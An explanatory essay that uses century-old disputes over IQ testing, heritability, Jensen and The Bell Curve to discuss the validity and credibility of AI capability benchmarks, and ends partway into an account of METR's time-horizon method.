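# What disputes over intelligence research teach about keeping AI capability evaluations credible

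## Intelligence tests, AI evaluations and what makes a measurement credible

Intelligence tests and AI capability evaluations both turn performance on a set of tasks into a number, which people who weren't involved in the testing use to make decisions. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to select children for a longer, more academic education. American courts consider IQ when deciding whether the state may execute a prisoner. AI scores have begun to have similar influence. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes benchmark results as increasingly influencing regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems. When so much depends on a score, people tend to overstate it if it benefits them and look for reasons to reject it if it harms them. Intelligence researchers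 have dealt with this for more than a century, while AI evaluators have faced it for only a few years.

### What an IQ test is

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up in class. The commission wanted special classes for these children and needed a way to identify them. Francis Galton in Britain, and later James McKeen Cattell in the United States, had measured eyesight, hearing and similar abilities on the theory that sharp senses went with a sharp mind, but this approach had recently failed. Minton (1998), in an introduction to Binet's work, reports that Cattell and his students compared these measures with academic grades and found no relationship.

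Binet tested judgment instead. He and Théodore Simon, a young physician, tried out tasks on children from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept thirty that separated the slow learners from the rest. They arranged these roughly by difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between words such as "boredom" and "weariness".

Binet and Simon made modest claims for their intelligence scale. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), they aimed to establish a child's condition at the time of the examination "and that only". They offered no prognosis and no opinion on whether a deficit was inborn. They wrote that the scale ranks children and does not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length, though "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure".

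Later users mostly kept the practice but dropped the reservations. In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tasks by age, putting a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A bright six-year-old could therefore have a "mental level" of eight. American translators rendered this as "mental age", which, as Minton notes, implied an ordered progression that Binet had not intended. Mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100 became the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Researchers also took up the question Binet had put aside and began to argue about heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, within one population and range of environments.

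Modern IQ tests compare a person with a sample of people of similar age, instead of dividing mental age by actual age. Scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the newest adult version of the Wechsler scales, which have been the most popular IQ tests in the world for over half a century. Seven of the WAIS-5's 20 subtests, including vocabulary, visual puzzles called matrices and a speeded coding task, make up the full-scale IQ. Pearson, the publisher, says these seven take 45 minutes. The comparison sample consists of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, chosen to match the United States census.

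Intelligence tests add up scores on tasks as different as vocabulary and speeded coding. The justification goes back to Charles Spearman, who argued in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, *g*, is a statistical summary of these positive correlations. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test.

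Researchers still dispute whether *g* is anything more than a summary. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects the main objections. Factor analysis, the technique that yields *g*, can show that a single common cause would explain the correlations between test scores, but it cannot rule out other causal arrangements that would produce the same pattern. An older objection, from the psychologist Edwin Boring in 1923, is that the concept is circular because intelligence is whatever the tests test. Treating *g* as shorthand for how someone did on a batch of tests avoids these objections, but anyone who does so can no longer cite *g* as the reason a person did well.

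### What a capability evaluation consists of

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, rather than how it tends to behave. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems.

The evaluator first picks the tasks, which may be multiple-choice science questions, programming problems or projects that would take a person hours. The next decisions are how to word the prompt, which settings to run the model on, whether it may search the web or execute code, and how many attempts it gets. To score the results, the evaluator may use an answer key, a program that checks whether the submitted code works, or a human or automated judge. The evaluator may also add a human baseline, the performance of people on the same tasks, which depends heavily on who those people are and what help they may use. Finally, the evaluator combines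 the scores into a summary number, usually a plain average. Two competent teams can make different decisions at every step and publish different numbers for the same model.

AI scores also show something like Spearman's pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a general factor in a smaller collection, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models, so that low figure is a hint at best. A common factor among models need not mean what it means among people. Newer models generally train on more data with more computing power, and that alone could raise all their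 scores together. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the objection about rival causes applies here as well.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. When 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about 29 days apart on average, their two full-scale scores correlated at 0.93, which is very high; 1 would be perfect agreement. The usual model behind such figures is classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

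φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. A person might misread one question and guess another correctly, but over many equivalent tests these errors cancel out.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that AI systems violate this assumption because a model's performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the surrounding instructions. They therefore add separate terms for these influences to the equation, beside the random error. A benchmark usually has only one wording for each question, so an evaluator can run it a hundred times and get nearly the same score every time, even though another wording would change that score. More elaborate models start from similar assumptions about error, including item response theory, which estimates test-takers' abilities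 and questions' difficulties together from right and wrong answers.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how a score is interpreted and used, so the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. Cattell's instruments may have measured hearing well, but they failed as measures of intelligence because the results had no relationship to grades or, presumably, to much else that people meant by the word. In its brief, Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions, which companies cite as evidence that a model reasons at graduate level. The model may reason at that level, but a high mark on multiple-choice questions is not enough to establish it. Stanford HAI advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

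Often nobody has done the matching. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or on none, and a little under half were presented without any argument or evidence that they measured it. Sometimes a benchmark tracks the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a score for general capability. On such a benchmark, a developer could show progress in safety merely by building a more capable model. Psychologists would say that the benchmark lacks discriminant validity, meaning that it fails to separate its subject from something it ought to be distinct from.

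### Values in the choice of what to measure

Better statistics would fix some of this, but *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that they could not fix all of it. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy" or "open-minded". Calling someone intelligent both reports what they can do and praises it, and no amount of data can settle which abilities deserve the praise. The argument extends to AI benchmarks, since a higher score is both a description of a system and a judgment that it is better.

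A benchmark's coverage depends on which tasks its designers choose. SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark, averaged scores on eight language tasks and was presented as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. Critics replied that the tasks had been selected for convenience. HELM, a later benchmark, is explicit that its list of tasks, which includes detecting toxic language, reflects a view of what matters socially. These choices also affect regulators. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the law, 61.6% went to the tendency to make things up, while the public benchmarks had no coverage of evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Thousands of separate decisions about what was worth testing, or easy to test,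 produced this imbalance, and no one need have intended it.

Values also affect which standard of validity people choose. Defenders of IQ tests show that scores predict health, schooling and occupation, which is persuasive because people care about those outcomes. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add an argument from inductive risk, which holds that people should demand more evidence before accepting a result when a mistake would do more harm to society. By that standard, a test meant to show that a model cannot help build a weapon needs much stronger support than a test that ranks chatbots on trivia.

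Their last point concerns the effects of adopting a measure. If a school gives low scorers fewer resources, those students may do worse later, and the original scores will look predictive. Benchmarks might work similarly, though the mechanism is less clear. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching sequences of text, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is particularly good with sequences. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reasonably leave open how much GLUE helped the transformer crowd out rival designs, because nobody can rerun the history with a different benchmark.

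However, choosing what a test asks does not determine its results. A committee may include subtraction because its members value arithmetic, but whether a given child can subtract is not up to the committee. The two philosophers accept this. Once the background choices are made, they write, "we should use only epistemic values to evaluate research", meaning values that serve the discovery of truth, such as accuracy and consistency. This narrows the disagreement and makes it important whether people set the terms of a test before or after they see the results. After a result they dislike, critics can reopen the choice of tasks and call their objection one of values, and evaluators can quietly change the scoring. The argument from inductive risk can be abused in the same way. A high bar for evidence is reasonable if people set it beforehand, but raising it after seeing the score gives them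 an excuse to reject any result they dislike.

### Credibility, and how to judge it

A measurement is credible when even people who dislike its result accept that it was made fairly. Validity depends on the evidence rather than on how people respond to the procedure, so a measurement can have either quality without the other. For example, a company may test its own model properly and publish a correct score, but outsiders will still discount the score because the company sells the model.

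Average performance on IQ tests in the United States rose by roughly three points a decade for about a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so people tested today score too high when compared with an old sample. Yet the publisher left the 1949 Wechsler test for children unrevised for a quarter of a century. The test was familiar to clinicians and reliable, but its scores drifted steadily upwards.

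Binet saw part of the credibility problem from the start, warning that parents' sincerity is "worth very little when it is in conflict with their interests". Parents who wanted a child to stay in the ordinary school would praise the child's understanding, while parents who wanted free board and lodging in an institution might coach the child to seem slow. His remedy was to have an examiner question the child directly instead of relying on the parents' account. This protects the result from the parents' interests but not from the examiner's, and Binet wanted anyone who wished to master the method to learn it at his school.

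Three questions help in judging any arrangement that is supposed to make a measurement credible.

- Did people with a stake in the opposite result accept the procedure? Approval from those who expected to like the answer counts for little, and acceptance before the answer is known counts for most.
- Did the result survive re-examination? Other people should be able to check the data, repeat the test or try it on a new sample, and get much the same answer.
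- Did the dispute narrow? Opponents need not agree in the end, but they should disagree about less than before, or at least agree on what evidence would settle the matter.

In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, a diagnosis that usually involves an IQ of around 70 or below. To correct for the Flynn effect, the American professional association for such disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year since the test's comparison sample was collected. The sample for the previous adult Wechsler test dates from 2007–2008, so a prisoner's score of 74 on it in 2024 would fall by about five points, to 69. Winter and colleagues report that courts have typically made this adjustment where they suspected disability. But they also examined two studies, of 186 and 98 people, in which the same individuals took an older Wechsler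 test and the new one, and the gain was only 1.2 points a decade. At that rate, the correction would be about two points and the prisoner's score would be 72.

So judges had largely accepted the procedure, but that does not mean prosecutors had. Re-examination gave poor support for the size of the correction, although the samples were small, practice on one test may have affected scores on the other, and the result does not extend to children. The dispute has, if anything, widened, since Winter and colleagues now ask whether the courts should rethink their guidelines.

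### Where the comparison fails

The worst episodes in intelligence research involved ranking human groups. People used test results to justify social hierarchies and the oppression of those near the bottom, and much of the bitterness in the field comes from that history. AI evaluation has no direct counterpart, because ranking one language model below another does not demean a race or a class. Evaluations can still hurt people, for instance when an inflated score leads a hospital to adopt a bad system, but the harm comes from how people use the system.

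IQ testing and AI evaluation also differ in who has a financial stake in the scores. Pearson sells the WAIS-5, an IQ test, and has no stake in whether a particular patient scores 95 or 105. An AI company sells the model being tested, and may also run the evaluation and decide which results to publish. Binet worried about parents coaching a child, but a developer controls everything its model learns from. That material can include the test questions themselves, a problem known as contamination.

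Researchers also have less time to check AI results than results about human intelligence. Publishers traditionally renew the comparison samples for intelligence tests every 10 to 15 years, and the latest adult Wechsler test took 16. A researcher can spend years checking a result about human intelligence and still be studying the same kind of test-taker. AI developers replace their models within months, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists this rapid change among the pressures on the validity of benchmarks. A careful re-examination may appear after the model has been withdrawn and the debate has moved on to its successor. Researchers will more often have time to check an evaluation's method than a particular model's score.

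## How heritability became a policy argument

Binet and Simon offered no opinion on whether a child's low score was inborn. In 1969 Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, argued that differences in IQ were largely genetic. He began his article by stating that extra schooling for disadvantaged children had apparently failed. In 1994 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray also drew conclusions about social policy from test scores and genetics, in their bestseller *The Bell Curve*. Both arguments relied on the heritability of IQ, a statistic that both supporters and critics often misread.

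### What heritability measures

Statisticians describe how much people differ in a trait by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest model, the total variance V_P is the sum of the variance due to genetic differences, V_G, and the variance due to everything else, V_E. Heritability, written h², is the genetic part divided by the total:

h² = V_G / V_P = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

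IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. If heritability is 0.6, genetic differences account for 135 of the 225, and environmental differences and measurement error account for the other 90.

Heritability estimates are shares of the differences among people, so they don't apply to a single person. In *How heritability misleads about race* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block quotes Murray making this mistake on CNN, where he took 60% heritability to mean that 60% of any given person's IQ was genetic. *The Bell Curve* itself avoids the mistake. Block notes that Herrnstein, who had died by then, was a professional on the subject.

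Heritability is also different from what most people mean by "genetic". Human genes produce five toes on each foot in any normal environment, yet the heritability of toe number is probably very low, because most of the variation comes from accidents and problems in the womb. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because a chromosomal difference predicted almost perfectly who did, even though the reason was social custom.

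Heritability also changes with circumstances. Block cites estimates for IQ of under 20% in infancy, about 30% in childhood and 50% in adolescence, and a Swedish study of older twins put it at 80%. One possible reason is that adults in a modern country live in more similar environments than small children do, which reduces environmental variation (V_E) and so raises the ratio. By the same logic, a country that gave every child an equally good upbringing would raise heritability without changing anyone's genes.

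### Estimating heritability from twins

Researchers usually can't measure V_G directly, so they compare two kinds of twins. Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins share all their genes. Fraternal (dizygotic, or DZ) twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The standard model assumes that twins resemble each other for two reasons, their common genes and their common upbringing. If c² is the share of variance due to upbringing, the correlations between twins' scores should be:

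r_MZ = h² + c²

r_DZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c² and leaves half of h². Doubling the difference gives the estimate:

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

If identical twins' IQs correlate at 0.86 and fraternal twins' at 0.60, doubling the difference of 0.26 gives an estimated heritability of 0.52. Upbringing accounts for 0.86 − 0.52 = 0.34, and the remaining 0.14 covers measurement error and whatever happens to one twin but not the other.

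The estimate depends above all on the assumption that the two kinds of twins have equally similar environments. Parents, teachers and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If that treatment affects IQ, the formula doubles the extra resemblance and includes it in heritability. If it accounted for 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.86, the corrected estimate would be 2(0.81 − 0.60) = 0.42 instead of 0.52.

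The formula also assumes that couples do not pair off by intelligence. If they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences, and the estimate comes out too low. Finally, the formula assumes that the effects of genes add together, without depending on one another or on the environment.

Even when all this holds, "due to genetic differences" can include effects that work through the environment. Block borrows an example in which people regularly beat red-haired children over the head, which lowers their IQs. Identical twins would share both the hair and the beatings, so the beatings would raise the heritability of IQ. The genes for red hair would affect IQ, but only because of how people behave, and the remedy would be to stop the beatings. Since researchers know little about how environments affect IQ, they can't tell how much of its measured heritability comes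 from indirect effects like this.

### Jensen's argument

Jensen's article in the *Harvard Educational Review* ran to 123 pages. Nine years later he summarised it in a short retrospective, *How much can we boost IQ and scholastic achievement?* (Jensen, 1978). The following outline of his argument is rough and adds the educational proposals from the original debate.

1. Psychologists can measure intelligence reliably, and IQ predicts achievement at school better than any other single measure. It also goes with occupation and income.
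2. Differences in IQ between individuals are largely genetic. Jensen put heritability at about 80%, relying partly on twin data from the British psychologist Cyril Burt that other researchers later discredited.
3. Genes contribute to differences in IQ between social classes, and it is reasonable to suppose that they also contribute to the average gap of 15 points between Black and white Americans.
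4. Compensatory education, the programmes meant to help disadvantaged children catch up, has produced no significant gains in IQ or school performance. More of the same is unlikely to work, so schools should adapt their teaching to individual children.

Jensen argued that schools could make more use of associative learning, the ability to memorise and connect things, rather than give up on anyone. He distinguished this ability from intelligence and held that racial and class differences in it were negligible. A March 1969 Washington Post column, *The Meaning of Dr. Jensen's Study of IQ Disparities*, mentions his very encouraging results in teaching deprived children to read by rote.

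Jensen was also more careful about race than his reputation suggests. The Post column quotes his warning that nobody had done an adequate heritability study among Black Americans. He called a strong genetic influence on the gap "a not unreasonable hypothesis", and Time's *Intelligence*, a news report on the controversy, brought that sentence to a wide public. In his retrospective he insisted that he had only ever called the question open. That understates his article's position a little, since the Post's columnist, who admired much of the article, understood him to favour the view that genes mattered as much between racial groups as within them.

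The discussion of race caused most of the uproar over Jensen's article, though it took up less than a tenth of the text. Jensen describes cancelled lectures, near-riots at colleges where he was due to speak, and threats that led to police protection for him and his family. Between 1969 and 1977, other publications cited the article 638 times.

### From differences within groups to differences between them

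In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the third step with an example about corn. Two handfuls of seed come from the same bag of ordinary, genetically varied seed. The first grows under uniform light in a uniform, complete nutrient solution. The plants reach different heights, and because their environment is identical, all of the variation is genetic and heritability is 100%. The second grows under the same light but in a uniformly poor solution. These plants also vary in height, again with a heritability of 100%, but all are stunted. The difference between the two groups' average heights is entirely environmental.

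So even perfect heritability within two groups doesn't show what causes the difference between them, or even the direction of any genetic difference, because the stunted plants might have come from the better seed. Lewontin later wrote in *Herrnstein's Tricks*, a letter in The Harvard Crimson, that he had been willing to allow a heritability of 100% among white Americans "for all the difference it makes to the question of race".

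Jensen called this a straw man. According to JanCoe's summary of the exchange, *Lewontin vs. Jensen debate*, Jensen agreed that heritability within groups could not prove a genetic difference between them, but said that Lewontin was confusing the possible with the probable. Jensen argued that the more heritable a trait is within two groups, the more likely it is that a difference between their averages is partly genetic.

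This reply has some merit. When a trait is highly heritable, the ordinary range of environments has less effect on it, so an environmental explanation of a large gap requires an unusually large difference in environments. Block grants that someone who knew nothing else about two groups might at first guess that the lower-scoring one was at both a genetic and an environmental disadvantage. But he points out that environment affects height in both men and women, and women are shorter on average, so the same reasoning would suggest that women grow up deprived of something that affects height. People avoid that mistake because they know something about how men and women live.

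They also knew something about the lives of Black Americans in 1969, only a few years after the end of legal segregation. In a response to Jensen quoted in Time, the population geneticist James Crow said it was foolish to deny that races might differ genetically in significant ways, but that nobody could predict the size or direction of such differences. He added that the difference between growing up Black and growing up white in America could account for the IQ gap by itself. The Post's columnist made a similar point, writing that genes certainly did affect the scores, because "they control the color of the skin". In Block's view, indirect effects like this one ruin even the initial guess, since high heritability among white people need not reflect any genes for intelligence.

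### From heritable to unchangeable

High heritability doesn't mean that education can do little, although many readers also drew that conclusion. Phenylketonuria, a rare inherited condition, shows why. People with the condition can't process phenylalanine, a substance in ordinary food, and they used to develop severe intellectual disability. A diet low in phenylalanine now prevents the disability without changing the gene.

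IQ has changed a great deal while remaining heritable. Between 1952 and 1982, the average score of Dutch 18-year-olds rose by 21 points, far too fast for genetic change to explain. The data are unusually reliable because the military tested nearly all young men, using a respected nonverbal test. Block notes that even researchers sympathetic to Jensen accept the data.

Lewontin observed that children's IQs may be stable in practice without being impossible to change. Jensen replied, fairly, that he had never said otherwise. His evidence was a record of disappointing programmes. That is evidence against those programmes but weaker evidence against others, and many critics at the time thought compensatory education had hardly been tried. Heritability adds almost nothing to either case, because it describes the effects of the environments children already have, and a new programme is meant to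 change those environments.

Lewontin asked Jensen what programme would follow even if the whole gap were genetic. Jensen answered that society had to examine every possible reason for inequality in a spirit of scientific inquiry. According to JanCoe's summary, Lewontin called this "nonsense" and said the obligation was to stop treating people unequally because they were Black, which didn't require genetics.

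### *The Bell Curve*

Herrnstein and Murray made a longer version of the argument with more data. They first claimed that American schools and workplaces increasingly sorted people by intelligence. They then used a survey that had given aptitude tests to more than 12,000 young people in 1980. Among white participants, test scores predicted poverty, dropping out of school, unemployment and crime better than parents' socioeconomic status did. Later chapters covered ethnic differences and then policy. Herrnstein and Murray were pessimistic about raising intelligence through social programmes, opposed affirmative action and wanted to return power from central government to local communities.

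*Cracked Bell* (1995), a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, is particularly useful because the reviewer wanted *The Bell Curve* to succeed. He praised Herrnstein and Murray for raising a forbidden subject and thought they had convincingly answered the charge that the tests were racially biased. Yet he concluded that the book failed as an empirical argument, which is how they had presented it.

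His main statistical objection is to how Herrnstein and Murray compared the effects of IQ and family background. They measured background by the parents' education, occupations and a single year's income, which was missing for many participants. They measured IQ with a test that partly covers learned knowledge and that participants took between the ages of 15 and 23. By then, years of parenting and schooling had affected the scores. When a statistical model combines a crude measure of upbringing with a precise score that upbringing has influenced, it attributes some of the effects of upbringing to the score. The reviewer even suggests that the IQ score may be the better measure of a child's environment.

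He also objects to how they built the score. They left out a timed arithmetic test because it correlated poorly with the others, although it predicted earnings better than any other part of the battery. Their argument was about social outcomes, so the tests needed to predict those outcomes, whereas a high correlation with *g* shows that a test's results agree with those of other tests.

Herrnstein and Murray were "resolutely agnostic" about how much of the racial gap in test scores was genetic, but thought it "highly likely" that some of it was. Their version of Lewontin's corn example used genetically identical seed, planted in Iowa and in the Mojave Desert. Plants grown from identical seed have no genetic differences, so heritability within each plot is zero. Lewontin's original example was powerful because heritability within each plot was 100%, which they did not tell their readers.

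Herrnstein and Murray put numbers on Jensen's point about probability. At 60% heritability, the environmental part of the variance in IQ is 90, so the effects of different environments have a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5 points. A gap of 15 points is about 1.6 of those. For environment alone to explain the gap, the average Black American would need to have a worse environment for developing IQ than about 94% of white Americans. Herrnstein and Murray found this implausible because incomes and schools did not differ nearly that much.

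The Dutch figures undermine this calculation. James Flynn, who documented the rise in IQ scores now called the Flynn effect, applied the same method to them. He found that 99% of the 18-year-olds of 1982 must have had a better environment for IQ than the average 18-year-old of 1952. This difference is larger than the one Herrnstein and Murray thought implausible, and it arose within one country in thirty years. Nobody knows what caused it, which suggests that income and school quality are poor guides to the environmental differences that affect IQ.

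Block also cites the anthropologist John Ogbu, who found that in several countries, children from groups with a caste-like low status scored about 10 to 15 points below the majority. The Buraku, long despised in Japan, appear to do as well as other Japanese after emigrating to the United States. This evidence is limited, partly because few emigrants want to be identified as Buraku.

Many of the book's opponents accepted its framing without noticing. If the only question is how much of the gap is genetic, "very little" still concedes a small genetic disadvantage, and "none" sounds extreme because it is at the end of the scale. Block points out that the scale continues past zero, since Black Americans might have a genetic advantage that worse environments outweigh, like the stunted corn from better seed. He does not think this is likely, but including the possibility makes "no genetic difference"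 a moderate answer.

### Missing heritability

Researchers can now look for the genetic differences directly in DNA. Twin studies usually put the heritability of IQ at 50 to 80%, but early DNA studies could account for only 10 to 20%. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability". Either the DNA studies missed variants, especially rare ones, or the twin estimates included some environmental effects.

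*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first published online in November 2025) is the largest attempt to decide between these explanations. It estimated heritability in two ways, using the same group of British volunteers. The first method measured how much more alike close relatives were than distant ones, across 171,446 pairs of relatives. The second used complete genomes from 347,630 people who were not closely related. Some pairs of such people are very slightly more similar genetically than others, and researchers can estimate a trait's heritability from how much more similar those pairs also are in the trait.

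Across 34 traits, the genomes accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability that the researchers had estimated from relatives. For a short reasoning test, the heritability estimate was 41% from relatives and 33% from genomes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For education, the estimates were 41% and 35%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* recounts how both sides declared victory. Those who think heritability is high pointed to the 88%, because it showed that rare variants accounted for much of the missing heritability. Their opponents pointed out that the gap had closed at a heritability well below most twin estimates. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, compares three kinds of DNA-based study, which put the average heritability of the traits they examined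 at about 30%. Twin studies of similar traits give 50 to 60%. Gusev concludes that twin studies give roughly twice the true figure.

There are good reasons to think the new estimate for IQ could be too high or too low. It may still be too high because genes, schools and jobs all vary by place in Britain. Before any adjustment, the genome estimates for IQ and education were between 48 and 61%. Adjusting for ancestry and then for increasingly fine geographical clusters lowered them to between 32 and 34%, but barely changed the estimate for height. Nobody knows whether the last adjustment removed too little or too much.

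But the estimate may also be too low, because the volunteers took only a brief test, which had a reliability of 0.61 in earlier studies. Random error in a test adds to V_E and so reduces heritability. Dividing 0.33 by 0.61 corrects for this and gives about 0.54, which is within the range of twin studies. The correction is legitimate, but as Astral Codex Ten notes, it can't explain why traits that don't depend on an intelligence test, such as white blood cell count, also came out well below their twin estimates.

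Comparisons within families remove much of the bias from geography and upbringing. A child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so researchers can account for the parents' genes and test whether the ones the child happened to inherit make a difference. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026) did this with 41,761 Norwegian families in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*. Accounting for the parents' genes lowered the estimated heritability, from common variants, of ten-year-olds' national school test results from 31% to 22%. The difference reflects factors such as parents' genes affecting the homes they provide and couples choosing partners like themselves. An earlier analysis of 178,076 siblings, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, found similar distortions for education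 and smoking but little for blood fats.

Other family studies disagree sharply. The Infinitesimal cites a comparison of about 80,000 pairs of siblings that estimated the heritability of education at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The one comparable study of IQ estimated 75%, but with low precision. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) instead predicted ability from a score that adds up the effects of many genetic variants. After correction for measurement error, this score correlated at about 0.5 with general ability, and it predicted differences between siblings nearly as well as differences between strangers. So genes may influence IQ more directly than they influence education.

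The evidence puts the heritability of IQ somewhere between about a third and three-quarters, with good arguments for several values in that range. Jensen's 80% now looks too high for most populations, and few researchers would defend a figure near zero. Both sides now agree that scientists can find most of the heritability they estimate from relatives in the same sample, but they still disagree about what twin studies measure.

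### Expert opinion on group differences

Better estimates of heritability would not settle whether genes explain IQ gaps between racial groups. Wainschtein and colleagues studied only people of European ancestry, and even there geography distorted the results for IQ and education. A comparison between racial groups would have to account for much larger differences in how people live. Studying Black and white twins together would not solve the problem, Block explains, because other people will treat a Black child as Black no matter which home the child is adopted into.

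Most geneticists and psychologists who have taken a public position see no good evidence that genes contribute to the average IQ gap between Black and white Americans, and much stronger evidence for environmental causes. A minority, mostly within intelligence research, still argues that genes play some part. Official statements haven't ended the argument. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* (Serpico, 2021) describes a 1976 resolution by the Genetics Society of America that had surprisingly little influence, though many people had expected it to settle the matter.

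Comparing siblings whose parents have mixed ancestry could in principle provide more relevant evidence, because the siblings grow up in the same home but inherit slightly different proportions of that ancestry. *Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population* used these differences to study 15 traits and found an effect on height. For education, it detected no genetic variation among siblings, but the margins of error were large. Even this design can't remove every environmental difference, since people may treat siblings differently according to how they look.

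### The chain from score to policy

Jensen, Herrnstein and Murray all inferred a trait from test scores, then made claims about what causes the trait, and then used those claims to argue for policies. Each step requires its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score is stable | Repeated testing of the same people |
| The score reflects intelligence | Evidence of validity, including what the score predicts and what else affects it |
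| Genes explain differences within a group | Studies that separate genes from environments |
| Genes explain part of the difference between groups | Groups with equal environments, or measures of environment good enough to adjust for |
| A programme is not worth running | Trials of that programme, with its costs and benefits |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Psychologists can give the reliability of an IQ test to two decimal places. They dispute the numbers for heritability, and they have no credible number for the genetic share of the gap between groups. But a reader who meets these claims in one argument full of correlations and percentages can easily trust the last claim because the first is well supported. If the test is perfectly reliable and each of the other four claims independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 24%.

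People who dislike a policy have a motive to attack the test used to argue for it, even when the test is the strongest part of the argument. Lewontin took the better approach of granting a high heritability and showing that the conclusion still did not follow. Reason's reviewer argued similarly about policy, saying that the genetic share of differences in skill would matter to a cost-benefit analysis only if it were 100% and nothing could compensate for it, which nobody believes. A purely environmental cause would not justify a programme either. Enough money might get even a child with an IQ of 65 through a calculus course, but that possibility alone does not justify spending it.

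Policymakers can test a programme without first settling what caused the problem. Jensen's own article described a trial in New York in which poor women received vitamin and mineral supplements during pregnancy. At age four, their children scored eight IQ points higher on average than children whose mothers had taken placebos. The Post's columnist asked, "With effects like that, why are we discussing anything else?" This was one study, and an effect that large would need repeating, but it bore directly on what a government might do.

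## How METR's time horizon became a policy argument

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI systems that other organisations build. In March 2025 it published a graph showing that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. Within a year, people were citing the graph in forecasts, newspapers and calls to slow AI development.

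The graph plots each model's time horizon, a measure as easy to misread as heritability. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, which starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four files takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

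METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them. It measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task's length would be two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

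Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the h and β for each model that best fit that model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a model has a 60% chance of completing a task half as long as its horizon and a 40% chance of completing one twice as long.

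Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR first estimated h, the 50% horizon, at 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. With an illustrative β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 289 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 29 minutes. So a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours may fail one in five half-hour tasks. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of eight seconds, but that figure is almost entirely extrapolated. One of the method's main authors says in a note for METR that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

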